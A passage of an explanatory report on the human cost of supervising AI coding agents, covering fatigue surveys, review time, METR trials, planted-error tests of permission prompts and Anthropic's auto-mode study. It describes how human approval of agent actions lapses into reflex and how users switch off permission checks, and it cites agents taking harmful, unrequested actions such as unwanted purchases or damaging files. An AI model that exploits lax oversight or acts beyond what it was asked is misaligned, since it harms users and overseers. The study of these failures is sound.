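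The interruptions did make the work feel harder. NASA-TLX scores were higher with robot faults than with no interruptions (p = 0.007), and higher still with messages (p = 0.0001 for messages against faults). Among people watching nine robots, the difference between robot faults and no interruptions was not significant. Participants also rated it harder to resume monitoring after a message than after a robot fault, by an average of 3.2 points on a 20-point scale. Dahiya and colleagues did not time the resumption lag.

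They recommend keeping unrelated interruptions away from people monitoring robots. The evidence is suggestive, but the two interruptions differed in more than their subject. One was answering questions about a video, and the other was retyping text, which people may find more tedious.

Questions from agents can also be disruptive, depending on what the person is doing when they arrive. If the engineer is reviewing the invoice feature and the agent working on it asks about refunds, the question is related to her work, like the robot faults, but if she is writing something else, the same question is an outside interruption, like the messages. Most of her stops are outside interruptions because she does other work while the agents run.

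### The "AI brain fry" survey

Experiments like these last only minutes, but two large surveys from 2026 asked workers about the strain of using AI over weeks or months. Both surveys received wide attention.

In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) describes the first, its survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the survey asked whether people had ever experienced "mental fatigue that results from excessive use" of, interaction with or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Among those who used AI, 14% said yes.

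Someone who answers yes to the question is both reporting fatigue and agreeing that AI caused it. The question also asks whether this has ever happened, so a person who felt fatigued one afternoon counts the same as someone who is exhausted every day.

The survey also compared people whose AI work required more and less oversight. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the high-oversight group put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These percentages compare ratings, so on a five-point scale, 14% could be a rise from 3.0 to 3.4. "Oversight" also had an unusual meaning here. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, and the example of low oversight is an agent completing administrative tasks. The comparison is therefore partly between chatbots and agents, and people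 who use agents could well be in the less tired group.

According to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, people who reported brain fry also reported 33% more decision fatigue and 39% more major errors than people who did not. Thirty-four percent of them intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. All of these results are self-reported, including the errors, and The Decoder notes that BCG sells advice on adopting AI. But the survey also found that people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower.

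### The "botsitting" survey

Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, half of them in the United States and the rest split equally between Britain and Australia. They call the work of making AI usable "botsitting" and put it at 6.4 hours a week:

| Activity | Hours per week | Closest part of the oversight burden |
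|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 | Instructing |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 | Watching and reviewing |
| Debugging its mistakes | 1.7 | Correcting |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 | Correcting |

Botsitting took 6.4 hours a week, or 37% of the time people spent with AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week. Producing work took 36%, and learning about AI tools or building agents took 27%. The survey covered every kind of workplace AI, so the 6.4 hours are not an estimate of the time needed to supervise agents.

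The workers also said that automation saved them about 11 hours a week. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* compares the two figures and concludes that more than half of the time saved is taken up by other work. That would leave a net saving of 4.6 hours. But when asked how much time a tool saves them, many people would already have subtracted the time they spend fixing its output, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

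Glean, which runs the institute behind the survey, sells workplace AI that draws on a company's internal data. One of the report's main findings is that workers are less worn out when their AI tools can reach the information they need, and Glean's product is meant to provide that access. The finding may be correct, but buyers have reason to want independent confirmation.

Debugging had the strongest link to fatigue. For every additional 10% of AI time spent on debugging, workers were "40% more likely" to report feeling worn out by AI. Hinds and colleagues say they report odds ratios for yes-or-no outcomes, so this probably means 40% higher odds, which is a smaller increase than 40% higher probability. In the United States, 33% of workers felt worn out by AI, which is odds of about 0.49 to 1. Raising those odds by 40% would give 0.69 to 1, or a share of 41%, which is about a quarter higher.

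### Why these surveys cannot show that supervision causes fatigue

People are poor judges of where their time goes, and they rarely sort it into "supervising" and "debugging" as they work. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had sped them up, when they had taken 19% longer. If people can be wrong about whether a tool saved them time on a task they have just finished, the difference between estimates of 1.7 and 2.2 hours for a typical week deserves little weight. Tired people may also remember the same work as having taken longer, which would create a link between reported hours and fatigue even if supervision didn't cause fatigue.

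Even accurate hours would not show that supervising agents exhausts workers, because exhaustion could also increase the hours. An exhausted worker might write vaguer instructions, get worse results and spend more time debugging them.

Something else could also cause both, and layoffs are a likely example in the botsitting survey. Workers spent 35% of their AI time on botsitting at organizations with no layoffs in the past year, and 45% at organizations that had cited AI in layoffs. People whose colleagues have just been laid off have more work and more to worry about, whatever their AI tools are like. Hinds and colleagues adjusted their main findings for role, industry, demographics, employment status, organization size and how heavily people used AI, but not for layoffs.

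In the survey, people who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent more of their AI time botsitting than those who gained least (40% compared with 33%). Checking may improve the work, or people who get good results from AI may give it harder jobs that need more checking.

An employer could get a better answer from an experiment in which agents ask questions immediately on some randomly chosen days and save them for an hourly batch on the others. Each engineer would fill in NASA-TLX at the end of the day, while software recorded how long she spent answering questions and resuming her own work. With enough days, personality, workload and fear of layoffs would even out between the two conditions. White and colleagues and Dahiya and colleagues used a version of this design, in which every participant went through each condition. Their studies each lasted a single session, which is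 too short to show the effects of supervising agents for months.

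## Measuring the cost of checking and correcting finished work

After the agent finishes a task, the engineer spends 6 minutes reviewing the work and an average of 4 minutes correcting it, which together make up half of her burden. This time is hard to measure because the agent is no longer running. Its log may show when she accepted the work, but not how long she spent reading it. Some faults are found only after she accepts the work, and somebody else may have to fix them.

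### Timing review and rework

Programmers usually submit finished work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that someone reviews before merging it into the main code. Sites such as GitHub record the time of each submission, comment and approval, and researchers often use these timestamps to measure how long review takes. But the intervals between them, like the waits in an agent's log, include hours when nobody was looking at the work.

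A closer measure is how long the reviewer has the change on screen. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) used this measure in randomized trials of a tool that wrote fixes for reviewers' comments. Reviewers who saw the fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at the change, because they felt responsible for checking the fix too. The increase disappeared when the tool hid the fix unless reviewers opened it. Few people would notice a 5.5% difference in their own reading time, so a questionnaire would probably have missed it.

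Rework time should run from when the engineer finds a fault until she accepts the repaired version, including the second review. Counting rounds of review is easier but less informative, because rounds vary in length. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

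At many companies, a colleague also has to review the change. The colleague would have reviewed the code if the engineer had written it herself, so only the extra review time should be attributed to delegation. If the colleague needs 10 minutes to review the engineer's code and 15 to review the agent's, delegating adds another five minutes of the team's time per task, which the engineer will miss if she times only herself.

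### The break-even rule

Delegating a task saves time only if:

instructing + contacts + review + (chance of correction × correction time) < time to do the task by hand

Here "contacts" means the minutes the engineer spends on permission prompts, stops and getting back to her own work, which come to 7 per task. Suppose a typical task would take her 45 minutes by hand. Delegating it costs 20 minutes, so she saves 25. The saving disappears if the agent's code takes 20 minutes to review and half the tasks need 30 minutes of repair:

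| Minutes per task | Original example | Slower review, more repair | Slower review, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Contacts | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Review | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected correction | 0.25 × 16 = 4 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **45** | **30** |
| Saved compared with 45 by hand | 25 | 0 | 15 |

The last column shows how much review limits the speedup from any agent. Even if the agent never made a mistake, the engineer would still spend 30 minutes per task, so she could work at most 1.5 times as fast as by hand. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates this limit for GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. An expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. If the expert reviews everything, even an instant and perfect AI system could make the work at most 3.7 times as fast.

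The chance of correction varies from task to task, so an average can hide a group of tasks that the engineer should do by hand. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analyzed 33,707 pull requests by coding agents. Maintainers merged 28.3% of them instantly, but others needed repeated feedback, or the agent abandoned them. Using simple features, such as the size of the change and the file types, a statistical model could select 20% of the requests and capture 69% of the most laborious ones. The engineer could similarly keep separate averages for small and large changes, and delegate only the kind that saves her time.

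### Errors that surface later

The break-even rule counts only the faults that the engineer corrects before accepting the work. If she stopped reviewing, her calculated saving would therefore rise from 25 to 35 minutes per task. Lijo calls some savings of this kind "moved time", because whoever finds the mistake will have to spend the time instead.

An auditor can count the errors left in accepted work by checking a random sample, including tasks done by hand, without knowing which tasks the agent did. Counting later bug reports takes less effort, but it misses errors that nobody has run into yet. It also makes recent work look more reliable, because that work has had less time to fail, so every task should have the same follow-up period, such as 60 days.

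Minutes and errors are different units, and the cost of an error depends on the work. Lijo therefore suggests reporting the cost at which the decision changes:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

Suppose the engineer's reviews catch every error. Skipping them saves 10 minutes per task but lets through an extra 0.25 errors per task, so it is worthwhile only if an escaped error takes less than 40 minutes to deal with. A misaligned column in the invoice spreadsheet might take less than that, but showing customers the wrong refunds would probably take longer.

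Lijo applies the formula to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some instruction in using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Measured by time alone, the GPT-4 group saved 11.5 minutes, or 30%, but they also made 0.245 more errors per task on average, which puts the break-even point at about 47 minutes per error.

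The engineer can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop reviewing. Suppose a fault takes 16 minutes to correct before release but ten hours to deal with afterwards. A six-minute review then saves time on average as long as more than about 1% of tasks are faulty. To be 95% confident that the agent's fault rate is below that level, she would have to review about 290 tasks in a row without finding a fault, which would take about 15 working days at 20 tasks a day.

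### Why fewer prompts can mean a longer review

Turning off permission prompts saves the engineer one minute per task, but she also learned from the prompts what the agent was doing. If she needs two more minutes at the end to work that out from the code, she loses a minute overall, even though her log records ten fewer contacts.

Mistakes also tend to take longer to correct when she finds them late. Suppose the agent asks in one prompt to install a software library that she doesn't want. Refusing takes six seconds. If she discovers the library only after the agent has built the whole feature around it, the correction takes 16 minutes. The prompts would save as much time as they take if they prevented one such correction in every 16 tasks. But if approval fatigue has set in and she no longer reads them, she spends the minute on prompts and still has to make the correction.

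To tell whether a change in prompts has helped, an analyst should therefore compare the total time per task, from instruction to the last correction. If the analyst compared only the time spent while the agent runs, almost any reduction in prompts would look like progress.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known test of whether AI saves developers time is a randomized trial by the research organization METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not appear faster when using AI by splitting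 their work into smaller pieces.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was available, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes reviewers requested, and usually recorded their screens.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

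Becker and colleagues labeled what the developers were doing in some of the screen recordings. On 44 tasks where AI was allowed, reviewing and cleaning up its output took about 9% of the time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. Checking and cleanup probably explain only part of the slowdown. On a task that took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, they would account for about 11 minutes, less than the 19 extra. Developers also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and sitting idle.

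The 9% covers only the checking that developers did themselves. Lijo reanalyzed METR's data and found that developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on fixes after a colleague's review when AI was allowed, and 9.7 minutes when it was not. That difference could be due to chance. The trial did not count the colleague's own time.

Lijo also shows that the size of the slowdown depends on how the analyst averages the tasks. The 19% figure describes the change on a typical task, but the developers' total hours rose by about 24%. An employer who pays by the hour would care more about the 24% figure.

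### What changed in METR's follow-up

The 2025 result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools and the way people use them have changed. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with no effect.

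METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI had begun to drop out of the experiment. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others.

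Agents also made working time harder to record. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and METR considers the times unreliable for those who used several agents at once. The engineer would have the same problem, because her agent runs for an hour on a task she could do by hand in 45 minutes. Timing the task from instruction to acceptance would show a slowdown, but it takes only 20 minutes of her own time, which is a large saving if she can use the rest of the hour well.

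Asking developers for their own estimates avoids these problems, but developers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew how far developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial.

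### Does a record of the agent's steps help?

Reviewers would need less time if they could see quickly where an agent had gone wrong. Many agents display a record of their steps for this purpose. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested such records in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser and displays a description of each action, screenshots and occasional summaries.

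In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, but only three participants noticed. Only two people realized that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. One found out because the agent prompted them, and the other happened to be watching. Everyone else would have had to find the assumption in a long record afterwards.

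The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others. Each summary was used on different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

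For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary record and four with the new version. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

| Average result | Ordinary record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
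| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when they missed a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgments out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version, so both extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers. The checklist therefore did not help participants catch more errors, though it may have helped them catch errors faster. With so few participants, the difference in speed could be chance.

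The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is more worrying, although it too is uncertain. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account. A requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met therefore got a green check mark, which gives a reviewer who trusts it less reason to look further.

The overall time saving, if real, is small. Cutting the engineer's six-minute reviews by the same 5% would save her six minutes a day.

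### Code review queues

If agents produce changes faster than people can read them, the changes pile up or people read them less carefully. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found signs of both at a large software company. They surveyed 2,590 people who review code there, mostly software engineers, in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review.

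Among respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 56% said that keeping up with the volume had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Overly large changes had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Reviews fell short of the thoroughness respondents wanted more often for 47% and less often for 19%. A developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed said of hurried colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". However, far more respondents said that descriptions of changes had improved than said they had got worse. These are all self-reports, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers.

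Most respondents who used AI to review code thought it made their reviews faster and better, but they found it no easier to keep up with reviews than respondents who didn't use it. AI review may still help, because the people with the longest review queues may be the most likely to try it.

A count of pull requests per reviewer would be better evidence of workload than a survey. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents on popular GitHub projects in 2025. The median person reviewed agents' work 17 times in up to seven months. That is a light load, but the count leaves out their reviews of human-written code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a much-quoted finding from a vendor, Faros AI, that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and had 91% longer review times.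 Teams chose how much AI to use, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

Yu and colleagues also compared each person's earlier and later reviews. The median wait between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, while the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first and most recent reviews. They conclude that changes were probably waiting longer and getting less scrutiny. But they had no record of how long anyone spent reading, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. They note that approval of human-written code fell over the same period. That makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient in general, but it is also what we would expect if the agents had improved.

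Automated reviewers can make waiting times look much shorter without saving people any time. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam, 2026) examined 248,641 agent-written pull requests that AI had reviewed. The median wait for the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when different products wrote and reviewed the code, and 4.7 minutes when the same product did both. A team that installed an AI reviewer could cut its average time to first review from hours to minutes while its human reviewers fell further behind. Analysts should therefore time the first human review separately.

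The number of changes that get no human review is harder to measure. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at 33,596 pull requests by agents on popular projects. By its counts, about 39% had any recorded review, and only 16% had a review that involved a person. The rest may have had some human attention, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, counted only merged changes. They found that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which is roughly the share for human-written changes. This does not necessarily contradict Yu and colleagues, because more changes may now get a human review while each review becomes less thorough.

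In 40.1% of cases, however, the only person who examined the agent's change was the developer who had asked for it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. The engineer's six-minute review of the invoice download could be counted either way, and if she reads the code before submitting it, GitHub will have no record of her review.

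## Testing whether supervisors still catch errors

Even a complete record of reviews and approvals would show only that people agreed to the agent's work, not that they had read it. Suppose the engineer gets 200 permission prompts in a day and should refuse one of them. She would approve 99.5% if she judged every prompt correctly and 100% if she approved them all without reading, so nobody could tell from her approval rate whether she had read them.

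The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users is just as ambiguous. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, partly because they reject plans far more often. But users who read every prompt carefully would also reject plans more often, since a plan can be unwelcome in many more ways than a routine command. The rate also leaves out prompts that users have turned off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

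In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than the others, so knowing about the risk does not seem to be enough to ensure close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

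Reading approval prompts carefully doesn't always help supervisors catch errors. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports and lists uninformative prompts as a factor in 31. These prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the file contains run.

### Planting harmless errors

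A planted-error test measures the catch rate directly. Suppose the engineer's agent is about to ask permission to run the tests for the invoice download. The testing software replaces that prompt's text with a request to upload the customer database to a public website. It records a catch if she refuses and a miss if she approves. Approving uploads nothing, because the software changed only the text.

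The supervisor must not know when the fake prompt will come, or she will read more carefully around that time. The software should choose the moment at random and record how many prompts she had already answered, so that an analyst can compare catch rates early and late in a session. It should also record how often she refuses ordinary prompts, because someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless as a supervisor.

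One person provides little data. If the engineer sees one fake prompt a day for 20 days and catches three, her catch rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 38%. More fake prompts would narrow the interval but make bad requests seem even more common than they are, and one a day already doubles the number she sees. Pooling a team's results works better. If 20 engineers see five fake prompts each and catch 14 of the 100, the interval for the team's catch rate is 8% to 22%.

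Airports have run tests like this for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns and explosives into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was fake, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must do more training.

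The method also works for finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, obvious failures or hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects, so asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor substitute for testing them. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

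### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of this kind for coding agents. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

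Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the AI reviewer in auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
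| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were less likely to refuse a command when a second check would have been most useful.

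Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. At ten prompts per task, the engineer would reach 50 prompts after five of her 20 daily tasks.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default. Auto mode became the default on August 14 for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user had chosen another setting. Enterprise customers and API users still had to turn it on, which gave administrators time to review the change. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

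### How far the result carries over

With this many testers, the 95% confidence interval for the human catch rate is narrow, at about 12% to 16%. We can be much less sure that developers would do equally badly on their own projects. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made the errors easier to catch. A developer checking a subtler command on a deadline could do even worse.

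Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between separate groups of people. If the vendor chose at random when to show the command, the groups should be similar. Otherwise, the late group may contain more people who click quickly, since they get through 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic does not report how the timing was chosen or how many testers were in each group.

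The comparison with auto mode also lacks a figure for how often harmless commands were blocked, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic says about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, which suggests that auto mode blocks far less than everything. But that figure does not show how many of the blocks were correct.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated the harm in each from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

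Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they did. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about six of the manual sessions and seven of the auto mode sessions, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. Anthropic's article does not include the flagging rates needed to settle this.

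Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it benefits if customers let agents run for longer. It did bring in an outside tester, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, which attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. The share that got through fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was convinced auto mode is better than constant approval by people, but he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation of its defenses against malicious instructions. These doubts are unlikely to reverse the result for obvious dangers, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide. They matter more for any claim about how often harm occurs in real use.

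### Telling good judgment from a habit of saying yes

A low catch rate can mean that reviewers can't recognize bad requests or that they are reluctant to refuse anything. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists took up in the 1950s, distinguishes between these explanations. It assumes that every request seems dangerous to the reviewer to some degree, and that the reviewer refuses any request above some threshold. Bad requests seem more dangerous on average, but some harmless requests seem more dangerous than some bad ones.

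*Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer can tell bad requests from harmless ones. Its usual measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds, in standard deviations. *Response bias* is the tendency to favor one answer, which depends on where the threshold is. Sensitivity can be calculated from two refusal rates:

d′ = z(share of bad actions refused) − z(share of harmless actions refused)

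The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. For a reviewer who refuses 14% of bad actions and 3% of harmless ones, the values are −1.08 and −1.88, so d′, the difference between them, is about 0.8. A reviewer who could not tell bad actions from harmless ones would score zero.

This reviewer has some ability to recognize danger but approves nearly everything. Telling her to be stricter would lower her threshold for refusing without improving her judgment. To catch half of the bad actions with a d′ of 0.8, she would have to refuse about 21% of the harmless ones, or roughly 42 prompts in the engineer's day. With a d′ of 1.8, she could catch half while refusing fewer than 4%. Prompts that explain more clearly what a command will do could raise d′ by giving her more information.

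The d′ of 0.8 is only a rough estimate of how well real supervisors catch errors, because the 14% comes from Anthropic's testers and the 3% from all Claude Code users. Some of the prompts those users refused may also have been bad ones.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports both rates for the same people. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

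These participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were bad. The catch rate also depended on the action. 79% of participants refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was traveling, but only 12% stopped it from calling the airport to confirm a flight. Since many people would welcome that call, a test should use actions that reviewers agree are wrong, and report the catch rate for each.

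Yan's results also suggest that showing people fewer prompts may not make them more careful. In another group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions automatically, so people saw only ten prompts, seven of them for bad actions. They blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, slightly less than the people who saw all 18 prompts. An 18-prompt session may have been too short to cause fatigue, which would have left little fatigue for the shorter list to reduce.

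Without refusal rates for harmless prompts, the decline in Anthropic's study has two possible explanations. If testers refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, their d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, meaning they had almost lost the ability to recognize danger. If that rate instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, their d′ did not change, and they had only become more willing to approve prompts.

### What earlier research predicts

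Psychologists have studied the same kind of failure since the Second World War. In 1943, the British air force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators missed German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his test, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. This loss of performance over time is called the *vigilance decrement*.

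According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such research, Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a long break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. The review also describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. Correct detections and false alarms both tended to fall over time, but d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, did not. People had therefore become more reluctant to report targets without getting worse at seeing them. Researchers still disagree about how general this result is, partly because a measured fall in sensitivity can be an artifact when people make almost no false alarms.

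An engineer who silently watches an agent is in a similar position to Mackworth's observers. A permission prompt requires an answer each time, so responding to prompts is more like checking a series of X-ray images. The main problem in those tasks is that targets are rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare (the *low-prevalence effect*). *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

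*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. Small studies tended to find larger shifts toward "nothing there", so the published average may be too high. The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. If most answers are "nothing there" and most of them are correct, people keep getting confirmation that targets are rare. A developer who approves hundreds of commands without ill effect gets similar feedback.

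Planting errors may partly offset people's tendency to miss rare ones, because it makes bad requests more common. In an experiment by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added either 50 displays with a known target or a mixed block of 50, with feedback afterward in both cases. When there were two kinds of target, people improved mainly at finding the kind that the researchers planted more often. A team that plants only fake database uploads may therefore train people to notice uploads and little else, and its measured catch rate would overstate how well they catch other dangers. The benefit also may not carry over to professional work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen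 each image.

Trusting an automated system makes people worse at catching its errors when they have other work to do. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people supervise an automated system that sometimes failed, and whose reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. Among people who also had other tasks, those with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing failures after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either system. The researchers called the failure to notice *complacency*. In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone does not cure it. The engineer writes her own code while her agents run, so she is closer to the people with several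 tasks. She is also most likely to stop checking an agent that has behaved well for weeks.

Medicine provides evidence from real work, where doctors dismiss most software warnings about dangerous drug combinations and reminders about overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed about 1.6 million alerts to 112 clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient.

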